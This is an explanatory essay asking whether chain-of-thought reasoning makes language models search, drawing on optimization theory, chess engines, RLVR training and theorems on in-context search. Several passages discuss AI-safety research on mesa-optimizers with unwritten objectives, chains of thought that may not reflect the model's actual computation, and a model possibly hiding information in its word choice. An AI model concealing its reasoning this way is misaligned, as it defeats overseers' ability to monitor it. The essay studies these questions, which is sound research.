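# Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Turn a Language Model into a Searcher, and Does It Then Fail More Systematically?

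## Direct answers, chains of thought and the two kinds of optimization

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Since 2024, developers have trained models specifically to write long chains of thought, and these reasoning models do much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer immediately.

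It is less clear what the extra text does. The model may still be applying a mapping from prompts to answers that was fixed in training, only with a longer output. Or it may have begun to search, producing candidate steps, judging them and using those judgements to decide what to try next. The difference matters for mistakes because a good search with a wrong criterion for accepting candidates could reach the same wrong answer repeatedly, while a learned mapping might scatter its errors.

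### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This computation is called a forward pass. The mapping from the text so far to those probabilities is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

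A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a network with sixteen layers performs sixteen rounds of processing per token, whether the user asks for the capital of France or the factors of a twelve-digit number.

A small program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can always take the most probable token, in which case the same prompt gives (nearly) the same answer every time. More often it samples, which means that it draws at random according to the probabilities. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability

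$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A low temperature puts almost all the probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. Two runs can first differ at a single token and end with different answers, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to each question. Ten samples might contain the same wrong number nine times, or nine different wrong numbers. A systematic error is one that recurs in the same form when one samples the same problem again.

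### The 24 puzzle

An old arithmetic puzzle shows what an immediate answer lacks. The player must make 24 from four integers, using each exactly once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. According to *24 Game*, a page on the programming-puzzle site Code Golf, the only solution for 1, 3, 4 and 6 is 6/(1 − 3/4). The bracket equals a quarter, and 6 divided by a quarter is 24.

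A model that answers directly must start writing the expression after a single forward pass. It may get this puzzle right if it saw it in training. Otherwise, its most likely continuation will resemble the solutions to similar puzzles, which usually use only whole numbers at every step. For example, 6 × 4 makes 24 but leaves the 1 and the 3 unused, and 6 × (3 + 1) makes 24 but leaves out the 4. Once the model has written "6 ×", it can't reach the correct answer, and it can't go back and revise when it gives only the answer.

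A search program can try every possibility. It combines two of the numbers, puts the result back, and repeats until one number remains. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps. That makes at most 3,888 routes, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

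A person would more likely work backwards. If the 6 is used in the last step, then 1, 3 and 4 must make one of 4, 18, 30, 144, −18 or 1/4. The most they can make is 4 × (3 + 1) = 16, which rules out 18, 30 and 144, and they cannot make −18 either. A few attempts at 4 fail, which leaves 1/4, and that is 1 − 3/4. The solver used each judgement to decide what to try next, and needed a handful of steps where the program might need thousands.

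A chain of thought gives a language model room for this kind of work, because each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass. A model that writes 500 tokens before its answer has run the network 500 times, and later runs can use what earlier ones wrote. The network's fixed depth therefore no longer caps the number of sequential steps. A failed attempt at 18 stays in the text, where later passes can take account of it, though they don't have to. A chain of thought may also be a single derivation in which the model never considers an alternative.

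### How developers train a reasoning model

Developers train models to produce long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful outputs more probable. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward came from a second model trained on people's preferences. Many reasoning tasks don't need this second model because a program can check the outcome, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The 24 puzzle suits RLVR because a few lines of code can evaluate the expression and count the numbers in it.

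DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in an especially bare way. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the company took an existing base model, skipped the usual imitation of worked examples, and rewarded it for a correct outcome (by matching the answer or running the code) and for putting its reasoning between the prescribed markers. The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the resulting "advantage" as

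$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model tries the puzzle eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, with a limit on how far a single update can change these probabilities. If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

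The reward applies to the whole response. A chain with three dead ends and a correct answer earns the same reward as a clean derivation, so training reinforces the dead ends too. The model can learn to backtrack without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that self-verification and reflection, passages in which the model judges its own earlier steps, appeared during this training. The released R1 model went through further stages, some of them supervised, partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages. RLVR has since become a standard component of training pipelines (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, 2026).

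### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, a researcher then at the AI-safety company Conjecture, supplied the vocabulary for the question about search in a 2022 post, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out an answer to the problem at hand by comparing options against a criterion. In symbols,

$$y^*(x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} U(x, y),$$

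where $x$ is the problem, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible answers and $U$ the score of an answer. The result is the $y$ with the highest score. A new $x$ requires a new computation.

An amortized optimizer does its work in advance:

$$\hat{y}(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x), \qquad \hat\phi = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(y, f_\phi(x))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of problems with their solutions, and $\ell$ is a penalty for missing the solution. Training selects the parameters $\hat\phi$ with the lowest average penalty. After that, each answer takes one evaluation of $f$. The name comes from spreading one large computation over many uses.

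Training can also maximize the average of $U(x, f_\phi(x))$ directly, without ready-made solutions. The procedure then uses the criterion, but only during training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, calls a model fully amortized if it has no access to the objective when it produces an answer, and semi-amortized if it uses the objective at that stage, typically over several iterations. A model trained with RLVR is fully amortized with respect to the external checker, which scores responses in training but is usually absent when a user asks a question. Any evaluation in the chain of thought then relies on what the model has learned about right and wrong answers.

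Millidge took the distinction from variational inference, a method in statistics. Suppose a statistical model explains an image $x$ by hidden causes $z$, such as which digit someone wrote and how slanted the handwriting is. The exact probabilities of the causes given the image are usually too hard to compute, so one picks a simple family of distributions $q(z;\lambda)$ and looks for the best-fitting settings $\lambda$:

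$$\lambda^*(x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z;\lambda)}\left[\ln \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z;\lambda)}\right].$$

Classical methods solve this problem separately for each image. The variational autoencoder, introduced in 2013, instead trains a network that maps an image directly to $\lambda$. In Amos's example, the network solves a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

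The shortcut often reduces accuracy somewhat, and statisticians call this loss the amortization gap. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compared it with the error from using too simple a family $q$. The two were about equal on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was much larger on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues had already applied the idea to action in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020). They classified planning algorithms as case-by-case optimization and most learned policies as amortized optimization. The 2022 post applied the same idea to debates about AI safety and, in a footnote, described chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimization.

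### What each kind costs in chess

A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each player, means considering about 810,000 sequences. Each further move multiplies that number by about 30. Good programs skip most of these sequences, but they still have to search again at every turn.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, paid up front instead. They had Stockfish, a leading search engine, score every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games. This came to about 15 billion scores and would have taken a single unparallelized copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters and sixteen layers to predict the scores. During a game the network rates each legal move and the program plays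 the best, without looking any further ahead. (For the first five moves it samples at a very low temperature, so that opponents cannot replay the same winning game.)

This searchless player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It did less well against other programs, scoring a rating of 2299 in a tournament where Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training scores, got 2711. Adding more layers seemed unlikely to help, since in tests with smaller networks, accuracy on chess puzzles levelled off at around sixteen layers.

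The strongest systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and its successor AlphaZero use a policy network to suggest promising moves and a value network to estimate who is winning, so that the search can ignore most of the tree and need not play each line to the end. Ruoss and colleagues measured how much the search adds by running the networks of AlphaZero and of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program on the same plan, with and without it. These are the tournament ratings:

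| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | With tree search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero with search should score about 94% against its own value network playing alone, by the usual rating formula. But Leela's value network without search comes within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with search. A good enough learned mapping can replace a lot of searching, so strong play is poor evidence that a system searches.

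The two kinds of optimization also overlap. Stockfish searches, but it evaluates positions with a neural network. The "searchless" player takes a shallow argmax, comparing about thirty moves by their predicted scores.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the open question

A mapping fitted to past problems may go wrong under distribution shift, when the inputs a model meets differ from those it trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, created such a shift with a playing-card version of the 24 puzzle. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The model's initial success rate under the new rule was 11.5%. From that starting point, further training to imitate solutions lowered the rate to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%.

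Lin and colleagues looked into why imitation fails here. They trained models on bare answers under the same fixed rule, then tested them with prompts that set the face cards to other values. They also ran a trick test in which the prompt stated a new rule but answers were graded by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models, did about as well on this test as on its training task, which means it was still applying the old rule correctly and ignoring the new one. This problem largely went away when the researchers varied the rule during training.

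That result complicates the simple version of the prediction, in which learned mappings err at random and searchers err consistently. These models wrote no chain of thought but still got the rule wrong in a consistent way.

A model that reasons in text does not fit neatly into either category. An amortized policy produces every token, but the tokens together may propose candidates, test them and drop them, much as AlphaZero's networks guide a search. If the comparison holds, longer reasoning should catch arithmetic errors, because checking exposes them. But checking the arithmetic does not expose a misread instruction. A model that takes "exactly once" to mean "at most once" will accept 6 × (3 + 1) as a solution, and rechecking the arithmetic will only confirm that answer. Do chains of thought actually work as searches? And when the input is unfamiliar, do the remaining errors concentrate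 on one wrong answer or spread over many?

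## What would make a chain of thought a search

Whether a chain of thought works as a search depends partly on what "search" means. People who disagree often have different properties in mind, and five of these come up repeatedly.

A process may do more serial computation, so that each step uses the results of earlier ones. It may produce several candidates. It may evaluate them with a test that better candidates are more likely to pass. It may revise, so that the outcome of the test changes what it tries next. Finally, it may have an explicit objective, a separate component that determines what counts as a good candidate and that someone could replace without changing the rest of the process.

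Solving the 24 puzzle backwards involves all five, since the solver moves on to another number to aim for after each failed attempt. The objective is also easy to swap, because the same method works if the target changes to 26. One solution is then 6 × 4 + 3 − 1.

The candidates in that example were intermediate targets, not complete expressions. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that people often work this way. A chess player, for instance, looks for threats because any good plan has to deal with them. Counting only the complete attempts in a chain of thought could therefore miss much of the searching. According to the same post, the standard search algorithms all generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow down the possibilities.

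### Multiplication, voting, backtracking and tree search

A language model can multiply 47 by 36 by writing 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1,410, then adding them to get 1,692. It will probably do better this way than if it has to give the product at once. Theorists have proved that extra serial steps let a network of fixed depth solve problems it otherwise couldn't. But the model never tries an alternative in this calculation, so a gain from longer output doesn't show that it searched. Dividing 1,692 by 36 as a check would add evaluation, but the model would be revising only if it redid a line after the check failed.

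Majority voting samples the same question many times and returns the most common answer. This produces many candidates, but each is generated independently, so the program can't use a mistake in one to improve the next. Counting votes is also a weak form of evaluation, because it measures how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer solves the problem. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over 25 samples will return the wrong answer about 85% of the time. If the program instead ran each answer through a checker and kept one that passed, it would have a proper evaluation, and its objective could be changed by changing the checker, but it still wouldn't revise its answers.

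A chain that backtracks is harder to classify. OpenAI published an example in September 2024 when it launched o1, its first reasoning model. The model had to work out a cipher in which "oyfjdnisdr" stood for "Think". In its chain of thought, it tried one decoding idea after another and worked out that ten letters stood for five. It also tried subtracting the alphabet positions of the first two letters, 25 − 15 = 10, and rejected that. Averaging them works, since (15 + 25)/2 = 20 and the twentieth letter is T. The same rule turns the other four pairs into H, I, N and K.

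As written, this chain has candidates, a test and a change of course after a failure, but the words may not reflect what the model computes. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist William Merrill says that nothing guarantees a meaningful chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts in the same article that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to produce faithful ones. A model might write three false starts and then the answer it would have given anyway. A "no" in the chain counts as revision only if it affects what comes next. One could test this by changing the "no" to a "yes" in the transcript and letting the model continue. A model may also evaluate a step inside a forward pass and write nothing about it.

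Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, puts the search outside the model. An ordinary program prompts the model for possible next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising each one is, and keeps the best few. If the task is to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model might suggest 6 − 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3, and 3/4, which leaves 1, 6 and 3/4. The first set can't make more than 9, so a good rating would eliminate it. Changing the rating prompt changes the objective. This system clearly searches, but the program decides what to keep, so its success is little evidence of what the model does when it writes a single chain.

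| | Serial steps | Candidates | Evaluation | Revision | Swappable objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Majority voting | Only within each sample | Yes | Only by counting | No | No |
| A chain that backtracks | Yes | Yes | If its verdicts track some criterion | If its verdicts change the next attempt | Perhaps, through the prompt |
| Tree of Thoughts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

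### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The AI-safety literature mostly uses a stricter definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A trained model that meets this definition is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is the mesa-objective. The training algorithm that produced it is the base optimizer, which has its own base objective. For a reasoning model trained with RLVR, the base objective is the checker's score. The mesa-objective, if there is one, is whatever the model has learned to search for, which no developer writes down.

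This definition requires candidates, evaluation and an explicit objective, but not revision. A program that scored all 3,888 routes through the 24 puzzle in a fixed order and returned the best would qualify. The definition also does not mention replacing the objective, but this is possible in principle if the system represents its objective separately. NicholasKees and janus call this retargetability, and expect it in any general-purpose search because a system that breaks a problem into subproblems needs a new target for each.

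The definition also concerns what happens inside a system, not how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the designer did the searching. One can infer an objective from the behaviour of almost anything, including a brick, though for a brick it may amount to "do what this brick does". Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define and said the choice of a mechanistic definition was deliberate. The paper acknowledges that this choice makes it hard to establish whether a given neural network is a mesa-optimizer, since researchers can see so little of its workings. A footnote adds that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

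Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the model the ability to do $x$ bits of its own searching on each problem costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the rest evenly over the $N$ kinds. The best choice is

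$$x^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $P = 100$ and, for illustration, $f(x) = x^2$, then with two kinds of problem the best choice is $x = 1$, which gives 50.5 bits per problem against 50 without search. With twenty kinds, the best choice is $x = 10$, which gives 10 bits against 5. Search is useful when problems are varied, because a model can't be trained for each kind separately. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Mathematics and programming problems are varied, but their solutions have far more in common than the toy model assumes, and a learned mapping can exploit that.

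### One forward pass or many

In a footnote, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* calls chain-of-thought prompting a very basic form of direct optimization and likens it to the deliberate planning people do when they concentrate. In a postscript, Millidge distinguishes optimizers that might form within one forward pass from those that might form across several. He suggests that a network that learns to fit a straight line to examples in its prompt may be an example of the first kind, perhaps running something like gradient descent in its layers. The second kind could arise when earlier passes write tokens that later passes read.

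A powerful search is hard to run in a single forward pass, because the pass has a fixed depth and each layer has its own weights. NicholasKees and janus note that a network that needed the same evaluation routine at several points would have to learn it separately each time. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* considers a network with at most 50 serial steps, each of 100 million multiply-adds, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. It argues that any search would have to share these resources with the rest of the network's work, and that training might do better to use them all for a good policy.

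A chain of thought reduces these obstacles. It lifts the cap on serial steps, and because the network uses the same weights for every token, the model needs to learn how to judge a step only once. The text also serves as memory, and Hubinger and colleagues listed the ability to save and recall information among the conditions that favour mesa-optimizers. But they expected pressure to finish quickly to make mesa-optimizers less likely, which suggests that developers who penalize long chains shift some of the work back to training.

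However, only the chosen token carries information from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it can hold at most about 17 bits. A model searching across passes therefore has to put its intermediate results into the text, though not necessarily in a legible form. Millidge suggested that a model might hide extra information in its choice of words, but he thought this would probably be hard to learn in ordinary text prediction.

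### The dispute over o1

OpenAI did not publish its method for o1, so outsiders had to guess. In its announcement, OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning and described a model that corrected its mistakes and tried a different approach when the current one failed. A chart showed accuracy rising with the amount of computation used to answer. Chess programs also improve with more time, and many readers concluded that o1 was running some kind of search.

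One popular interpretation was that o1 searched implicitly, meaning that nobody had programmed a tree search but reinforcement learning had taught the model to do the same sort of work within one chain of thought. The cipher example fits this well, although OpenAI chose which examples to publish.

Researcher Nathan Lambert at first guessed that OpenAI rewarded individual reasoning steps in training and used a verifier to choose among possible next steps when o1 answered. In his Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued for a simpler explanation, in which one model writes one long chain and the "search" takes place during training, as reinforcement learning explores for responses that earn a reward. He showed that the chart didn't require a search procedure either, since one could sample many answers to each question, sort them by length and plot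 the accuracy for each length. Lambert had also seen phrases like "wait, let me check that" appear several times in a chain when his team ran its own RLVR training for unusually long.

The two accounts are closer than that title suggests. In both, a single model writes a single chain, and no program expands a tree. Lambert denied that o1 needed a search procedure like Tree of Thoughts, which is compatible with the implicit reading, where the model proposes, evaluates and revises candidates within the text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later showed that Lambert's recipe was feasible, but not that OpenAI used it.

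In a related argument about mesa-optimizers on AI-safety forums, sceptics had maintained for years that search is inefficient compared with learned heuristics and that training selects hard for efficiency. A model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare a million, but then most of the selection happens in generating those million. Picking one plan out of 10<sup>100</sup> takes about 332 bits of information, and comparing a million plans supplies at most 20 of them. The other 312 have to come from whatever proposed the plans.

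After o1, critics found this argument ironic, because AI companies were now spending heavily on long chains of thought, which looked very much like inefficient search. Sceptics replied that everyone had expected longer thinking to help, and that it is a big step from there to a model with an explicitly represented goal that could be replaced to redirect the search. The critics answered that you can redirect a reasoning model by changing the prompt or the evaluator. The sceptics responded that this was nothing new, because a new prompt gives any chatbot a new task.

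The sceptics seem right about mesa-optimizers. Longer thinking also helps with long multiplication, which involves no search, so gains from longer thinking can't show that a model represents a goal. But the sceptics' efficiency argument has lost some force against search in the weaker sense, now that developers are willing to pay for the extra computation. The argument was always strongest against blind enumeration. A maze-solving program can use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide which path to extend. This heuristic works for any exit, so a search can use a good heuristic and still have a replaceable target.

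There is still disagreement about whether the goal would be part of the model or come from the prompt. A person can use the same planning ability for unrelated goals, such as organising a trip and settling a neighbour's complaint. If a reasoning model works like that, its target comes from the prompt and changes with every task, so it is unclear what its single mesa-objective would be. Some sceptics would not call such a system a mesa-optimizer. A wrong target could still misdirect a whole chain of thought, whether or not the model has a lasting goal.

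### Is the search itself amortized?

A more fundamental objection applies to every chain of thought, however much it backtracks. The same learned policy writes all of it, including "wait, try again". Training has already fixed how likely the model is to propose a step, doubt it or stop, given the text so far. If $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the question, $c$ a chain of thought and $a$ an answer, then

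$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \pi(a \mid x, c).$$

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is a sum over all the chains of thought it might write before that answer. Seen from outside, the model is a fixed mapping from questions to probabilities of answers, like a model that answers directly. On this argument, the model has merely learned what searching looks like, and the search procedure is itself amortized.

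On an unfamiliar problem, the policy may propose nothing useful, approve a bad candidate or write "wait" out of habit. More time doesn't guarantee that it will find a solution. Millidge observes that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best solution, while an amortized one only models the solutions in its training data more accurately. The program that tries all 3,888 routes through the 24 puzzle is certain to reach 6/(1 − 3/4), but a language model could make 3,888 attempts and return to 6 × 4 in most of them. The model also has to learn its standard for accepting a candidate, so that standard can be wrong.

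A model can amortize a method during training and still need to compute the answer. Stockfish's programmers wrote its search procedure long before any particular game, and with fixed settings the program also maps positions to moves. It still searches, because nobody stored the result of comparing the possible moves in the position it is given. If the objection ruled out search altogether, it would rule out Stockfish too. Schoolchildren likewise learn long multiplication once and then have to work out 47 × 36.

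This changes what the policy has to learn. A model that answers the puzzle directly has no chance to recover from a false start. To solve it by searching, the model needs to try 3/4 at some point, see that 1 − 3/4 is 1/4, and recognize that 6 divided by 1/4 is 24. Each of those steps is much easier to learn than answering directly, and turns up in many other problems. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about mazes. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn through one large maze, so training that favours compact solutions might produce the method even if it uses only one maze. Whether training has produced such a method in a particular reasoning model is an empirical question.

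### A matter of degree

Whether a chain of thought is a search is better treated as a matter of degree, much as *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum. A model carries out search-like computation in a chain of thought to the extent that it produces candidates, judges them, and uses those judgements to decide what to try next. In-context search is search-like computation within a single chain, where the failed attempts stay in the text.

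The influence of a judgement is measurable in principle. Let $h$ be the text up to the point where the model judges a candidate, and let $s$ range over the possible next steps. One can then compare the model's continuations after a rejection and after an acceptance:

$$\Delta(h) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \big|\,p(s \mid h, \text{reject}) - p(s \mid h, \text{accept})\,\big|.$$

The value is 0 if the verdict makes no difference to the next step, and 1 if the two verdicts never lead to the same next step. A high value is not enough to make the chain a search, because a model's next step could depend heavily on verdicts that are random. The verdicts also have to separate candidates by some criterion, which is the chain's objective whether or not it matches what the user asked for.

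Long multiplication without checking is not search-like on this definition, and neither is majority voting. Tree of Thoughts is strongly search-like, but this describes the program and the model as a combined system. The definition doesn't require an explicit, swappable objective. Such an objective matters for the stronger claim that a model is a mesa-optimizer, which needs evidence that the model represents an objective internally and searches for outputs that score high on it.

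## How trying and rejecting steps in context can beat repeated sampling

Suppose a prompt lists a thousand rearrangements of five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A person would track the cups one rearrangement at a time. A model that answers directly has to work out the final positions in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers can look at all the earlier tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from the known result that a transformer without a chain of thought can only solve problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which are roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve for inputs of any length. Following the cups probably isn't one of them, though this depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. If the conjecture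 holds, any given transformer without a chain of thought will fail once the list is long enough.

A long enough chain of thought removes the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the model can write a step for each item in the input, it can follow the cups, or any other process with a fixed number of states. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified architecture.

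In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result, that a transformer that writes $T$ steps can compute whatever a logic circuit with $T$ gates can. They also trained transformers on three tasks that seem to require serial work, including combining permutations, as in the cups example. Without a chain, the networks needed a great many layers or failed completely. With a chain, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

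A model can also get more steps without writing. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) study latent thought, in which a network feeds its internal states back into itself instead of choosing words. Such a network can carry out independent operations simultaneously, so it may need far fewer rounds than a chain of thought, which takes about one step per operation in Xu and Sato's construction. But a chain of thought makes random choices, which let it estimate some counts, and sample from some distributions, that latent thought can't handle without randomness.

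These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Following the cups, like long multiplication, also needs no search. A chain of thought could run a search program in principle, since a transformer with an unlimited chain can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes in its review of such results. But blindly trying 2<sup>100</sup> paths would take impractically long, so to do better, a search has to use information from its failed attempts.

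### Going back to the mistake

*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) describes reasoning as a walk through a tree. The problem is at the root, each branch is a possible next step, and some paths lead to a solution. The paper's example is a proof that no pairwise coprime positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 6c^2$.

A solver could compare the sizes of the numbers, but this fails when $c$ is the smallest. The solver could then check whether both sides are even, but $a$ and $b$ might both be odd, which gives no contradiction. Comparing remainders after division by 3 works. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and at least one of $a$ and $b$ is not a multiple of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. The attempt with even numbers contained no false statement, and the solver had to follow it to find out that it didn't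 help.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose an explicit depth-first search for such problems. The model extends its reasoning until a validator accepts it. If the reasoning gets too long first, the model returns to the last step from which a solution was still possible. They give two conditions under which a model can learn to do this efficiently. After a good beginning, it must have at least some fixed probability of producing a good next step. It must also be able to learn which step to return to when given a long failed chain. The second condition relies on hindsight, since it is often easier to see where an attempt went wrong than to know in advance which step to take.

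This procedure removes failed branches from the context, but today's reasoning models usually leave them in. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) ask whether a model can search as efficiently with failed branches left in.

### How a rejected step changes the next attempt

Wolf and colleagues split an attempt $y$ at problem $x$ into steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A step here is a meaningful move, such as "divide by 3", not a single token. Before it has failed at anything, the model produces a given attempt with probability

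$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

This distribution is a prior, or initial guess about which attempts will work, and it can be a poor one for long problems. If the model takes each step correctly with probability at most $p$, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability at most $p^n$.

After a failed attempt, the model reflects and flags one step as wrong. The flag applies to that step together with everything before it, so the same move can remain acceptable after a different beginning. Let $h$ be the steps so far, $a$ a possible next step and $\ell_0$ its original score, which works like the scores in the sampling formula for tokens. The new score is

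$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, n(h,a),$$

where $n(h,a)$ is the number of flags on that step and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the model reacts to each one. Every flag multiplies the odds of taking the step by $e^{-\eta}$. Suppose there are two equally likely options and $\eta = \ln 3$. One flag on the wrong option raises the probability of the right one from 1/2 to 3/4, a second raises it to 9/10, and a third to 27/28. The network's weights don't change. Its behaviour does, because the flags are now part of the text it reads.

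### Twenty steps with two options each

If a problem has 20 steps with two options at each, and the model chooses correctly half the time, an attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^{20}$. Independent sampling therefore needs 1,048,576 attempts on average.

Now suppose that after every failure the model identifies the earliest wrong step and never takes it again. Only 20 wrong steps lead off the correct path, and each failure rules out one, so if the first 20 attempts fail, the 21st must succeed. The average is about 19 attempts if the model starts over each time, and 11 if it resumes just before the mistake. With 40 steps, this method needs at most 41 attempts, while independent sampling needs about a trillion.

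The saving comes from finding the earliest mistake. Half of all possible paths start with the wrong first step, so flagging that step removes all 524,288 of them, while flagging the last step removes only one.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Real models don't have perfect judgement or memory. Theorem 4.3, the main result of Wolf and colleagues, replaces them with four weaker assumptions:

- After any correct beginning, the base model takes a correct next step with probability at least $\gamma$. It can be small, but it can't be zero.
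- Once the same first mistake has appeared in $m_r$ failed attempts, reflection identifies it with probability at least $p_r$. When reflection misses the first mistake, it flags a later wrong step and never a correct one.
- The model responds to flags by lowering scores according to the formula above.
- Each new attempt starts from the beginning or from an earlier point in the text, but never from a point beyond a flagged step.

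Let $W$ be the largest number of options at any step, and $\delta$ the risk of failure one is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model finds a solution within

$$T = \widetilde{O}\left(nW\left[m_r + \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\eta\,p_r}\right] + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_r^2}\right)$$

attempts, where $\widetilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The formula is for problems with a single correct path. The proof counts the wrong turnings off that path, of which there are at most $nW$, and works out how many flags each needs before the model effectively stops taking it.

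The hidden factors are large. For the 20-step problem, with $\eta = \ln 3$, $m_r = 0$ and a reflection that finds the first mistake half the time, the explicit bound in the proof is about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of success. That is far more than 21, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and a model might do much better. Doubling the problem to 40 steps raises the bound to only about 4,900.

The bound also depends only weakly on $\gamma$. If the right step has probability 1/1000, independent sampling needs about a thousand tries to find it. If one wrong alternative has all the remaining probability, seven flags with $\eta = \ln 3$ are enough to make the right step more likely than not.

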